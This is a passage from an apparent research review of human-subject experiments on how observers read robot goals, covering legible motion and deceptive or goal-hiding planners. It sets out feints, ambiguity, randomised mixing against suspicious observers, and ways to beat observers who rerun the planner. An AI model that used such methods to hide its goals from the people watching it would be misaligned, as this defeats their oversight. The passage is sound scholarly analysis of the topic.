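Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people for the driving study and kept the 161 who correctly identified the car's two possible goals. Each person saw one set of examples, designed for the exact learner or for one of the five approximate learners. Participants then looked at six new situations, chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

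Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one, but the best, which used physical distance and a fixed tolerance, beat it (p = 0.025). Models based on lost reward, which include the Boltzmann observer, did worst on average, although the differences between the three distance measures could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Huang and colleagues picked the best of the five approximate models after seeing the scores, rather than naming it in advance. Multiplying the p-value by five, a common but crude correction, gives 0.125. Their simulation had already pointed to physical distance, so the choice was not arbitrary, but a fresh sample would have been a better test. The sets also differed in length, with only one example in the exact learner's set, but this may not matter much because the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

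They later recruited 33 more people and kept 28, to test whether planned examples work better than showing the car in eight random situations. The best approximate model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but not reliably (p = 0.23). The exact learner's single example seems to have done worse than the random ones. If that difference is real, planning for the wrong observer was worse than not planning.

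People also made a mistake that none of the learner models predicts. Those who had seen the car only merge in front tended to assume that it always did so. In situations where it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. In the models, an example of the car's real behaviour never counts against its true objective, so it should not mislead anyone this way. Huang and colleagues therefore made two further sets of examples that covered all the car's driving strategies, one random and one using the best approximate model. They tested these on 63 new people, of whom they kept 53.

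| Examples compared | What differs | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate learner and exact learner | Assumed learner and number of examples | 0.025 |
| Best approximate learner and random | Whether the examples are planned | 0.23 |
| Random with coverage and random | Coverage of strategies | 0.159 |
| Best approximate learner with coverage and random | Planning and coverage | 0.049 |

Correcting for four comparisons would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and none of these results would be significant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the last result is significant only before such a correction. They also compared the new participants with people recruited earlier, instead of randomly assigning everyone to a group.

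Only the first comparison in the table isolates the observer model, and even there the number of examples differs. Directly comparing the two sets with coverage would have been another good test, but Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison. They infer that the learner model is useful because the planned set with coverage beat the random baseline and the random set with coverage did not. This doesn't show that the two sets differ from each other. The study therefore gives some evidence against assuming a perfect learner, but little evidence about which imperfect learner to assume instead.

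### What the observer can see

Assumptions about what the observer sees are easier to test, because an experimenter can control the observer's view. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) compared plans for an observer who sees everything with plans for an observer with a particular viewpoint. To someone looking from the side, a swing of the hand to the right may be barely visible, but the further of two bottles appears higher up. The viewpoint planner projects the path and the bottles onto the observer's view and calculates the costs there, so it signals the further bottle by swinging the hand upwards instead.

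Each pair of paths had the same duration and cost, so the comparison isolates the effect of the observer model better than the driving study does. In one experiment, 196 people watched a dot from the side, at a low angle. The viewpoint plan was more legible (p = 0.04), but scores for both plans dropped near the end, when the dot moved down towards its goal. Several people wrote that the dot seemed to be changing goals.

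In another experiment, people watched a simulated robot arm from one of two angles and gave 278 usable responses. They identified the goal correctly 20% of the time with the plan for an all-seeing observer and 44% of the time with the viewpoint plan. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, guessing would have been right half the time, so the plan for an all-seeing observer misled them and even the viewpoint plan did not make the goal clear. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot may also need to use its head and torso.

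They also tested what happens when the robot is hidden for part of its path. Their model assumes that the observer estimates the hidden robot's position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Since no movement behind the obstacle can change her belief, the planner moves the robot straight while it is hidden, which lets it make larger swings where she can see them. In the test, 94 people watched a dot pass behind a screen with a small window in it. The planner that accounted for the screen sent the dot past the window, while the other planner's path swung wide and missed it. The first path was more legible (p = 0.01). As the model had predicted, the difference was greatest while the dot was behind the screen and nearly disappeared once it came out.

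A robot moving through a room may have several observers with different views. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, simulated a restaurant in which five diners at one table look in different directions, each with a fixed 120-degree field of view. A robot waiter approaches either their table or another. For each diner, the planner chose a path that makes the robot's goal clear while keeping the robot near the centre of that diner's view. It also chose a path for an observer who sees the whole room. The 300 participants watched all of these paths from all five seats, 60 videos in total, and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching.

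The tailored paths helped the two diners who could see least of the room, and a third when the robot was coming to her own table. These diners were sure of the right goal for a longer stretch at the end of the path. Diners with a better view gained little or nothing. One of them did no better with her tailored path, although she could see the robot for all of it and for only 41% of the all-seeing planner's path to her table. She could already see the beginning of the all-seeing planner's path, where that planner puts most of the cues to the robot's goal.

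Because each participant watched from every seat, the study also shows how people did when a path made for one seat was viewed from another, which Huang and colleagues had tested in simulation. When the robot was going to the other table, people often did worse with a path made for another diner than with the one made for their own seat. When it was coming to their own table, there was no reliable difference. The loss depended on more than the distance between diners. The neighbour on a diner's right did better with that diner's path than the neighbour on the left, probably because the one on the right could see more of the room.

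Taylor and colleagues' comparison isolates the observer model but changes several parts of it at once. Their planner takes account of the diner's field of view, no longer assumes that the diner has seen the whole path, and no longer gives extra weight to early signals. So the improvement may not come from the field of view alone.

The tailored paths also made people waver more. For the two diners with the narrowest views, the average number of times they became unsure again while the robot was heading to their own table rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for one and from 0.38 to 0.81 for the other. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a sharp turn in the path. The planner assumes that diners compare detours, but when the researchers asked participants how they worked out the goal, 158 mentioned the direction of movement, 92 the robot's eyes or where it was looking, and only 63 its distance from the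 tables. Someone who judges by direction may mistake a sharp turn for a change of goal, even if the robot has been closer to the right table all along.

In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) built a planner for a restaurant robot that uses direction to show whom the robot is approaching. At every step, the planner predicts the robot's route to each person nearby, then steers it in a direction that is close to the route to its true target and different from the other routes. They showed 132 people videos of the first three quarters of a simulated robot's path, in three parts, and asked whom it was approaching. The legibility score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to early answers. Its confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner. The improvement came in the first two parts of the path. The study compared only legible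 with ordinary planning, so it cannot show whether direction is a better basis for an observer model than efficiency.

### When the observer has to act

A person who works with a robot has to act on its goal as well as recognise it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* describes a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues in which people acted on the goal they predicted for a robot arm. They preferred legible motion to both direct reaches and motion that only avoided obstacles. The study again compares legible motion with ordinary motion, and people's preferences are less direct evidence of legibility than how soon they recognise the goal.

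In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control the same movement. The robot guesses what the person wants to reach and moves in a way that makes its guess clear, so the person can hand over control sooner if the guess is right. Legible motion reduced users' effort by 27% but lengthened the average task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Effort fell by 47% in simulation, perhaps because simulated users follow the assumed observer model more closely than real people do. The experiment measures the benefit of legible motion but does not compare observer models.

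Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, asked what a person walking towards a robot needs to infer. Participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. The walker needs to know which side the robot will pass on. The usual legible planner would instead signal the robot's destination, which is already clear from its direction in a hallway.

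The first of two studies, each with 45 people, compared planners that signalled the robot's destination with planners that signalled the side on which it would pass. All the planners used the same underlying controller, so the study isolates one part of the observer model, the list of goals the observer considers. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side, especially if it kept updating that side as they approached. They also rated the robot as more competent and the encounter as less demanding. The extra benefit from updating is harder to attribute to the observer model, because a robot that updates its passing side also adapts its route to the person.

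The second study tested distracted people. Goyal and colleagues' observer model uses an inattention parameter in place of 1/β. In the two-bottle example, raising this parameter from 1 to 5 would lower the probability the observer assigns to the true goal after the direct reach from 0.88 to 0.60. Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but it did not consistently improve their ratings of the robot.

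Smooth walking is only indirect evidence of what someone believes, since a person can walk smoothly because the robot has moved out of her way. Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the avoiding the robot did and how early the person committed to a side. An early commitment suggests that she has understood where the robot will pass, unless she is following a convention such as keeping to the right.

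## Deceptive behaviour tested on people

People sometimes misread an agent that is not trying to deceive anyone, so a wrong guess about a deceptive plan does not by itself show that the plan worked. The experimenter has to know how often people guess wrong about ordinary behaviour in the same scene. Comparing people's beliefs with those the observer model predicts can help show whether the model explains the result.

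### Feints by a dot and a robot arm

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the legible planner's model of the observer, who compares detours, but reverses the objective. Its planner searches for the path that minimises the average probability she assigns to the true goal. With two goals, this path exaggerates its movement towards the decoy. Other objectives make the path switch between the goals or keep both equally likely to the observer.

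Six people and a professional animator first designed deceptive paths for a dot on a screen. In 67% of the six people's paths, the dot moved toward the decoy as a feint, often circling it before leaving. It switched between the goals in 14% of the paths, and its goal stayed ambiguous in about 5%.

In the first test of the planner, each of 234 people watched part of one path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The path was the direct one, the planner's, the animator's or one participant's circling path. All three deceptive paths fooled more people than the direct path did, except that near the end the planner's path was not reliably different from the direct one. At that point, 65% of those watching the planner's path picked the true goal. The circling path fooled people for longest.

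A person's design therefore beat the planner's, at least late in the path, but the observer model may not be the cause. Circling the decoy looks efficient only for reaching the decoy, so the planner's formula would probably have rated that path highly. The planner searches by making small, smooth adjustments, which makes quick changes of direction hard to produce.

Another 313 people watched paths that exaggerated, switched or stayed ambiguous, each stopped at one of six points. As the model predicted, exaggeration fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. But exaggeration and ambiguity fooled people more often than predicted, and switching less often. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the choice of stopping points affected the result for switching.

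People's comments on the switching path suggest that some went by the dot's last movement and others by the side where it had spent more time, rather than comparing detours. On the ambiguous path, the dot moved straight up the middle. Many people were unsure of its goal, but a surprising number were very confident of one or the other. About half the guesses were right, as the model predicted, but the model also predicted that each observer would be undecided. If confident people act on their guesses, a planner trying to hide its goal has failed with those who happened to guess right.

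The planner also worked on a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In a test with 120 people, the arm's feint fooled many more of them than a direct reach did. Here some viewers did reason as the model assumes, commenting that the first movement would be inefficient if the arm were going for the other bottle. When the arm turned towards its true goal, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of its angle. A few others guessed the true goal from the start, but for mistaken reasons to do with how the arm's joints work.

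### Three deceptive planners compared

Savas and colleagues tested their own planner, which uses a maximum-entropy observer, against Dragan and colleagues' planner and Masters and Sardiña's simple rule of visiting a decoy first. In the first experiment, 320 people watched an agent cross a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two possible goals. Each person saw one path up to 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of its length.

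Savas and colleagues' path led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the path from Dragan and colleagues' planner, whose step-by-step search can stop at a local optimum. The decoy-first rule also led to more wrong guesses than the shortest path and Dragan and colleagues' path (p < 0.001), although it does not calculate what the observer believes. In a simple scene with a well-placed decoy, a planner may not need a detailed observer model.

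The second experiment had 240 people and four possible goals. This time the shortest path already ran through the decoy nearest the true goal, so the decoy-first rule produced the same path and had no advantage. Savas and colleagues' planner beat the decoy-first rule on every measure, but it did not reliably beat Dragan and colleagues' planner on people's first guesses or their confidence. Savas and colleagues also asked people for the second most likely goal, and those who saw their planner's path were more likely to leave the true goal out of both answers than those who saw the path from Dragan and colleagues' planner (p < 0.001). This matters if, for example, an opponent can guard two places.

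(The overall test printed for the first experiment has the degrees of freedom for three planners and 240 people. That is the design of the second experiment, so the figures may be in the wrong place.)

These planners differ in their objectives and search methods as well as their observer models, so one outperforming another does not show that its observer model is better. The comparison with the shortest path is informative because Savas and colleagues generated that path with their own planner, setting the observer's efficiency parameter α to 20, which describes someone who expects hardly any efficiency. The resulting path fooled people a tenth as often as the deceptive one. A planner that wrongly assumed such an observer would therefore have lost nearly all its ability to mislead these viewers. The test is crude, since 20 is an extreme value and the paper does not list the settings behind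 the deceptive path, but it favours a model in which people expect efficient behaviour.

### When ordinary behaviour is already hard to read

Savas and colleagues' first experiment had plenty of room to show an effect, because viewers rarely misread the shortest path. Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation*, found much less room in a simulated hospital, where a robot makes three deliveries and may want to keep them private. They adapted the three kinds of deceptive arm motion into strategies for choosing tasks:

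- Alternating, based on switching, never lets the robot take two actions in a row for the same delivery.
- Multitasking, based on ambiguity, favours actions that advance several deliveries at once, even if the plan gets longer.
- Diverting, based on exaggeration, adds an irrelevant stop before each stop that serves a delivery.

The two baselines were an optimal plan, the most efficient way to make all three deliveries, and a sequential plan, which finishes one delivery before starting the next. Each of 160 people watched five videos, one per strategy, and tried to name the provider, recipient and item for every delivery. The videos showed where the robot went and whom it dealt with, but not what it handed over.

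| Plan | People who identified none of the three deliveries | People who did not feel confident in their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting | 75.0% | 58.8% |
| Alternating | 74.4% | 50.6% |
| Multitasking | 69.4% | 42.5% |
| Optimal | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Sequential | 44.4% | 36.9% |

All the other plans hid the deliveries better than the sequential plan (p < 0.001), but none of the three hiding strategies reliably beat the optimal plan. With only the sequential plan as a baseline, alternating would have appeared to keep another 30% of people from identifying any delivery, but compared with the optimal plan, the figure is 7%. An efficient robot already mixes its tasks, for instance by picking up two items on the same trip, so it does much of what the alternating strategy was meant to do.

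How much a planner can gain from deception is limited by how accurately the observer guesses its goal under ordinary behaviour. Suppose there are n possible goals and the observer would pick the true one with probability p. A hiding plan that leaves the observer guessing evenly lowers that accuracy to 1/n, a gain of p − 1/n for the planner. A misleading plan can at best lower it to zero, a gain of p. With four goals and p = 0.30, perfect hiding gains only 0.05, and any detour it needs may outweigh that gain. Misleading could still gain 0.30, because an unsure observer can still come to believe something false.

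A wrong observer model also matters less in such a scene. If the ordinary plan hides nearly as well as the best hiding plan, a planner that hides badly still leaves the observer almost as uncertain as the best plan would, provided that its plan is no easier to read than the ordinary one. The main drawback is the extra actions it takes.

The strategies in the hospital study imitate deceptive motions without calculating what an observer would believe, so the result does not show that a belief-targeting planner would also have failed. The study could also have missed a small benefit. It measured deliveries, so someone who worked out which patient the robot served but picked the wrong item apparently scored nothing for that delivery, even though the robot's visit to that patient may be the private fact. Diverting did make people less confident than the optimal plan did (p < 0.01), which could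 matter if unsure people are less likely to act on a guess. Sullivan and colleagues think the drop in confidence may be because the diverting plans were longer and demanded more attention.

They recommend specialised strategies for robots with a single task and for observers with computer assistance. A robot with only one task has nothing to interleave, and nearly all the path-planning experiments involve only one task.

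### People who expect deception

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested two planners that hide an agent's real goal on an algorithm and on people. They warned the people that the agent might hide its destination. Both planners use one Q-function for the real goal and one for each decoy. A Q-function gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards.

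The ambiguity planner first works out how far the agent's actions so far fall short of the best actions for each goal:

Δ = sum over steps of [Q(action taken) − Q(best action)]

Δ is zero for a goal if every action was optimal for it, and negative otherwise. With equal priors, the probability of each goal is proportional to exp(Δ). From the actions that still make progress towards the real goal, the planner chooses the one that leaves these probabilities as even as possible, measured by entropy. (The printed formula minimises entropy, but the text describes maximising it.) For the two bottles, moving up the middle gives an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and the direct reach gives 0.53 bits.

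To avoid endless zigzagging between goals, the planner drops a decoy from the calculation when the next action would take the agent no closer to it. Eventually only the real goal is left, and the agent goes straight to it.

The ambiguity planner's probabilities are an observer model, although Liu and colleagues write that neither planner has an explicit one. If future rewards are not discounted and each action's cost is a negative reward, the shortfalls add up to minus the cost difference, so exp(Δ) is the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 1. Liu and colleagues also describe these probabilities as being from an observer's perspective. They had a good reason to avoid modelling a particular observer, since a plan made for one is optimal only if the real observer reasons the same way, which they consider unlikely. But a path that is ambiguous under this planner's probabilities may not look ambiguous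 to someone who has other costs or priors in mind.

The claim is fairer to the irrationality planner. It scores a path as irrational if the path is wasteful for every goal, and picks the action with the highest value of

(1 − α) × value for the real goal + α × irrationality

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α of Savas and colleagues, and setting it to 0 gives honest behaviour. A path's irrationality depends on how much it wastes relative to the goal it suits best. In the two-bottle example, the path up the middle wastes 0.6 units and the outward swing wastes 0.5, so their irrationality scores are nearly the same. Yet the cost-difference observer favours neither goal after the middle path and gives the true goal a probability of 96% after the outward swing. Because the planner has no model of beliefs, it cannot distinguish inefficient paths that hide the goal from those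 that reveal it.

Liu and colleagues ran both planners on 40 grid maps with three or five goals and on 10 Pacman maps. A recognition algorithm that did not account for deception gave each goal a probability as the agent moved. The deception score was the highest probability for any decoy minus the probability for the true goal, averaged along the path.

| Agent | Average deception score from the algorithm | Compared with the honest agent |
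|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | p = 0.04 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | p = 0.009 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 | −0.009 | p < 0.001 |

The results label the last agent 0.6, though the set-up gives its α as 0.5. Even for this agent, the true goal stayed slightly ahead on average, which is a good result for a planner that aims to hide a goal instead of promoting a decoy. But the agent sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguity planner's paths were much shorter.

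Liu and colleagues recruited 69 people and showed each 38 randomly chosen clips from the grid maps. Each clip stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of a path, and people estimated how likely each destination was. The deceptive planners fooled people too, more so with five goals than with three, and the results broadly resembled the algorithm's. With three goals, though, people were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity planner than about the honest agent after 75% of the path. The difference was under 3%, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise.

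People were also less accurate than the algorithm overall, even about the honest agent. After 25% of a path, their accuracy was close to chance, so a planner hiding its goal had almost nothing to gain at that point. Early on, their deception score for the honest agent was above zero, meaning that they favoured a decoy. The algorithm never did so for that agent. For the deceptive agents, people still favoured a decoy after 75% of the path, when the algorithm favoured the true goal.

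Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning led people to misread honest paths, and that the deceptive paths worked for longer because people judged more slowly. But the people differed from the algorithm in both skill and suspicion, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A person may favour the wrong goal because they misjudge the shortest route round an obstacle, or because the warning makes them distrust an agent that has finally started heading for its real destination.

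The scoring method may also explain part of the effect. A person who picks one of three goals at random, and is certain of it, scores 1 for a decoy, two times in three, and −1 for the true goal, for an average of 0.33. With five goals the average is 0.60. So if Liu and colleagues scored each answer before averaging, people who were guessing would make an honest path look deceptive.

The obvious remedy would have been a recognition algorithm that allows for deception. Liu and colleagues knew of only one, and they thought it would not be a fair test because their irrationality planner is based on the same idea. Another remedy is to vary whether participants are warned about the deception beforehand. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) describes an experiment in which one group is warned and the other learns of the deceptive purpose only afterwards. Both groups see two kinds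 of ordinary behaviour, ambiguous and exaggerated. If the groups have similar skills, a difference between them on ordinary behaviour would measure suspicion alone.

### Samples, warnings and pay

| Experiment | People | Ordinary behaviour | Warning | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and colleagues, circling and planned paths | 234 | Direct path | None mentioned | Not given |
| Dragan and colleagues, three strategies | 313 | None | None mentioned | Not given |
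| Dragan and colleagues, robot arm | 120 | Direct reach | None mentioned | Not given |
| Savas and colleagues, two experiments | 320 and 240 | Shortest path | None mentioned | Not given |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 160 | Optimal and sequential plans | None mentioned | $7.57 for 30 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | 69 | Honest, optimal path | Yes | $4 for about 11.5 minutes |

Even the larger studies collected few answers for each case they tested. Dragan and colleagues and Savas and colleagues assigned about 20 people to each combination of path and stopping point. If half of 20 people guess wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. A sample this size can detect a feint that fools nearly everyone, but it cannot show precisely how people's beliefs change along a path. Liu and colleagues collected about 2,600 answers, but spread them over 480 clips, so each clip had only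 five or six.

Where the papers report pay, participants received a flat fee for finishing, so wrong guesses did not reduce their pay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlike settings in which missing a deception could be devastating. Higher stakes would probably make people study the path more carefully and also distrust it more. These changes could have opposite effects on how well people interpret an honest path, so it is hard to predict whether a guard with something to lose would be easier or harder to fool than these participants.

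### When people have been fooled before

People can also become suspicious through experience. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to steal the bottle a robot arm was reaching for, with more points for acting faster. After two honest practice rounds, the arm made a feint. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Three thought the arm had needed to move that way, for example to stretch out, and two thought a programmer had scripted the motion. On average, players trusted the robot less after the feint, but some would probably have treated its next movement as an ordinary reach.

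The last experiment repeated the deception six times. Each person watched a dot travel half its path towards one of two goals, guessed the goal, and then saw where the dot went. Of the 60 people recruited, 51 gave usable answers, about 17 for each of three strategies. One strategy always made the dot appear to head for the decoy, and another always kept its path ambiguous.

The third strategy came from game theory. If the dot always points to the decoy, people can learn to choose the opposite goal. If it points to the decoy at random half the time, people gain no advantage by believing or disbelieving it. The strategy therefore feints in the first encounter, when people do not expect it, and afterwards chooses at random between a feint and a legible path.

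In the first encounter, the feint fooled everyone and the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth, feinting every time was less effective than ambiguity (p < 0.01), though the two did not differ reliably over all six encounters. The literal observer was a very good model of people at first and a worse one after they had seen several outcomes. With two goals, an ambiguous path can't fool much more than half the people, but it also gives them no false signal that they could learn to reverse.

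The mixed strategy fooled more people overall than either of the others. Its random choices were slightly lucky, because it feinted four times out of six when the expected number is 3.5. A person who always believed the dot would therefore have been wrong four times. People mostly kept believing it, even in the sixth encounter, perhaps because it had sometimes been truthful. Dragan and colleagues expect this trust to fall to about one half with more encounters, but six are too few to test this. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, by contrast, the observer is a program that keeps learning over hundreds of encounters.

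## Observers who suspect, reason recursively or learn

In Dragan and colleagues' repeated game, a dot's feint fooled everyone the first time, but by the sixth encounter some people had stopped believing it. A simple model of a mixed audience includes a share q of observers who infer the opposite of what the motion suggests. When the robot arm heads for the left-hand bottle, these observers guess that it will take the right-hand one.

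Suppose the planner scores 1 if the observer picks the wrong bottle and 0 if she picks the correct one, minus the usual 0.1 for each extra unit of path. A feint towards the decoy adds two units and fools everyone except the inverters, so its expected score is 1 − q − 0.2. A direct reach adds no units and fools only the inverters, so its expected score is q. The feint is better when 0.8 − q is greater than q, or when q is below 0.4. If the path penalty for the feint is c instead of 0.2, the threshold is (1 − c) / 2.

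A planner that assumes a literal audience always feints. If q is 0.3, feinting is still the better choice, so the planner loses nothing by misspecifying the audience. If q is 0.5, the feint scores 0.3 and a direct reach would have scored 0.5, so the planner loses 0.2.

### Levels of reasoning

An inverter reasons one step further than a planner that feints. Game theorists call these steps levels, and each level is the best reply to the one before it.

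| Level | Who | Expects | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observer | An agent that ignores her | Believes the apparent goal |
| 1 | Planner | An observer who believes | Feints |
| 2 | Observer | A feint | Picks the opposite goal |
| 3 | Planner | An observer who inverts | Reaches directly |
| 4 | Observer | A direct reach | Believes the apparent goal |

The level-4 observer behaves exactly like the level-0 observer, and the sequence repeats from there, so reasoning at a higher level is not an advantage in itself. The planner does best when it is one level above the observer it actually meets. For example, a level-3 planner that meets a literal observer reaches straight for its goal and fails to deceive it, although a simple feint would have scored 0.8.

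Any fixed behaviour in this game can be defeated, so the game has an equilibrium only if behaviour is partly random. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Here, the planner's part is to mix feints and direct reaches equally, as Dragan and colleagues did after the first encounter. If 40% of observers invert, feints and direct reaches both score 0.4, so the planner has no reason to prefer either.

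A planner that feints half the time scores 0.4 on average, whatever q is. That is useful when the planner has no information about its observers, but it could score much higher against credulous ones. If only one observer in ten inverts, feinting every time scores 0.7, so a planner that assumes equilibrium play scores 0.3 less than it could.

The path up the middle adds 0.6 units but gives observers no cue to invert. If they guess evenly, it scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, which is more than randomising scores. Mixing feints with direct reaches is worthwhile only if the penalty for staying ambiguous exceeds 0.1, perhaps because an obstacle stands in the middle.

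### Observers who can rerun the planner

An observer with a copy of the planner can run it once for each bottle that could be the goal, instead of guessing how deceptive it is. If she finds that it starts left when the goal is on the right, and right when the goal is on the left, she can identify the goal from the first movement. If the planner conceals the goal by starting up the middle in both cases, the opening is the same and she learns nothing from it.

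Sreedharan and colleagues describe this attack on planners that hide a goal from an observer with coarse sensors. Suppose the planner pursues goal A and leaves a sensor record that a plan for goal B could also leave, but the planner would have left a different record if its goal were B. An observer who knows how the planner chooses its plans can then rule out B.

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy is to pick a goal at random from a set of k and leave the record of a plan for that goal. This works because the agent would have been equally likely to arrive at the same set and pick the same goal whichever member was the true goal. An observer who sees the record therefore multiplies the prior for every member by the same number, and if the priors are equal, each member ends up with a probability of 1/k.

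The set has to be random too. Suppose k is 2 and goals A, B and C lie along a road in that order, with B closer to A than to C. A planner that always pairs its goal with the nearest alternative uses the set {A, B} for A and for B, and {B, C} for C. An observer who knows this rule can tell that a record fitting both B and C means the goal is C. If the planner draws the second goal at random, {B, C} is equally likely whether the goal is B or C.

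A planner can protect itself against this observer by producing the same behaviour, or the same random mixture of behaviours, whichever goal in the group is true. For the two bottles, feinting every time fails this condition, but feinting half the time meets it because the arm then starts to the left equally often for both.

### When both sides want the goal known

The two sides can reason to different depths even when they are cooperating. Suppose a robot is either getting a glass of water, which needs only a cup, or making tea, which needs a cup and a teabag. When making tea, a robot that ignores its audience is equally likely to fetch either item first, while one that signals its goal fetches the teabag first, because water doesn't need one.

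An observer can start helping after the robot fetches the first item. Helping with the correct task is worth 1 to both of them, helping with the wrong one is worth −3, and waiting is worth 0. The two tasks, tea and water, are equally likely. If the robot fetches a cup, a literal observer gives water a probability of two thirds, which is too low to justify helping, so she waits. An observer who expects the robot to signal its task reasons that it would have fetched the teabag if it were making tea, so she takes the cup to mean water and helps.

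| Robot | Observer | Value when getting water | Value when making tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its audience | Literal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Signals | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores its audience | Expects signals | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Signals | Expects signals | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both mismatches fall short of the best result, but only the observer who reads too much into the robot's choice does worse than two literal partners. This is an instance of Milli and Dragan's result that a robot loses less by taking a teacher literally than by looking for teaching that isn't there. A signaller chooses its actions to do well with a literal observer, so the signaller and literal observer do at least as well as two literal partners. A literal observer already responds as well as anyone can to an agent that isn't signalling, so replacing her with one who expects signals cannot help.

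The first step fails in deception, because the observer loses what the planner gains by adapting to a literal observer. For legible planning, the result favours planners that make their goal clear to a literal observer over planners that rely on people noticing what the robot didn't do. It also suggests that someone used to a robot that signals its goal may misread an ordinary one.

### Observers who lose confidence in wasteful behaviour

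An observer may trust her conclusions less when an agent behaves oddly, even if she doesn't work out why. The cost-difference observer never does this, because any earlier circling by the agent cancels out of her comparison.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, show that the standard formula can do even worse, raising a goal's probability when the agent wastes movement. Under the convention that gives the true bottle a probability of 0.81 after four units of a direct reach, two units of circling beforehand raise it to 0.87, and further circling raises it towards 0.88. This happens because the convention lowers the likelihood of the best-fitting goal when the path is efficient, and that effect fades as the agent wastes more movement. In their own example, an agent walks towards one of three goals and then loops on the spot. With β at 0.1, the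 formula gives that goal a probability of 0.42 on the agent's first visit to the spot and 0.48 on its tenth.

The cost ratio in Persiani and Hellström's observer model has a different fault, which Masters and Sardina identify in a recogniser by Vered and colleagues that uses the same ratio. If the agent's path is wasteful enough, the ratio favours whichever goal is furthest away. Suppose one goal is 10 units away and another is 20. The agent wastes 20 units, then heads straight for the nearer goal, which adds 4 units to its route to the further one. The ratio is 10/30 for the nearer goal and 20/44 for the further one, so the further goal looks more likely.

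Masters and Sardina keep the cost difference but let β depend on how sensible the behaviour looks. They compute the cost ratio for every goal and take the highest:

rationality = highest value, over all goals, of (cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan containing the observed actions)

β = rationality^γ

β is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal. If it is wasteful for all of them, β falls, which evens out the probabilities without changing the goals' ranking. The constant γ sets how quickly this happens. With γ = 2, the probability of the looping agent's apparent goal drops from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, barely above the one-third that an even split between three goals would give.

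Exaggerated legible motion is deliberately wasteful, so it might fail with this observer. The two-bottle example can test this. Each row gives the probability of the true goal after the arm makes the movement described, with γ = 2 for the observer who reacts to waste.

| Movement | Extra length for the true goal | Literal observer | Observer who reacts to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four units straight at the true goal | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
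| Four units in the usual outward swing | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Four units straight out to the side | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Twenty units of circling, then four at the true goal | 20 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Four units straight at the decoy | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The moderate swing still convinces this observer more than a direct reach does, and would become less convincing only if γ were above about 9. Moving straight out to the side, however, leaves this observer less sure than a direct reach would. Among all straight opening moves of four units, a literal observer is most confident after one that adds 1.7 units to the route. The observer who reacts to waste is most confident after one that adds about half a unit, which is almost exactly the usual swing. A legible planner with this observer model would therefore limit its exaggeration without the ceiling on path cost that Dragan and Srinivasa had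 to impose.

Their viewers also did best with a moderate amount of exaggeration, so the model matches the general pattern. Some viewers gave up on the largest swings because the dot seemed to be heading for neither object. The model does not reproduce this reason, because Masters and Sardina's observer considers only the listed goals and cannot suspect that the dot is heading elsewhere.

The last row of the table shows a limit of detecting deception through wasted motion. A feint starts as a perfectly efficient path to the decoy, so it arouses no doubt until the arm turns. If the arm then moves four units towards the true goal, the literal observer assigns that goal a probability of 0.89, while the observer who reacts to waste assigns it 0.81. Her caution slightly helps the deceiver by making her slower to believe the truth.

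### What people find suspicious

Masters and Sardina suggest that a recogniser could treat falling confidence as a warning of deceptive intent. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested which behaviour makes people raise an alarm. Thirty people watched videos of a robot pushing boxes in a warehouse, a robot moving round a hospital, and vehicles delivering chemicals. The instructions explained which outcomes were dangerous, such as a robot touching an MRI scanner, and warned that someone might have tampered with some of the robots.

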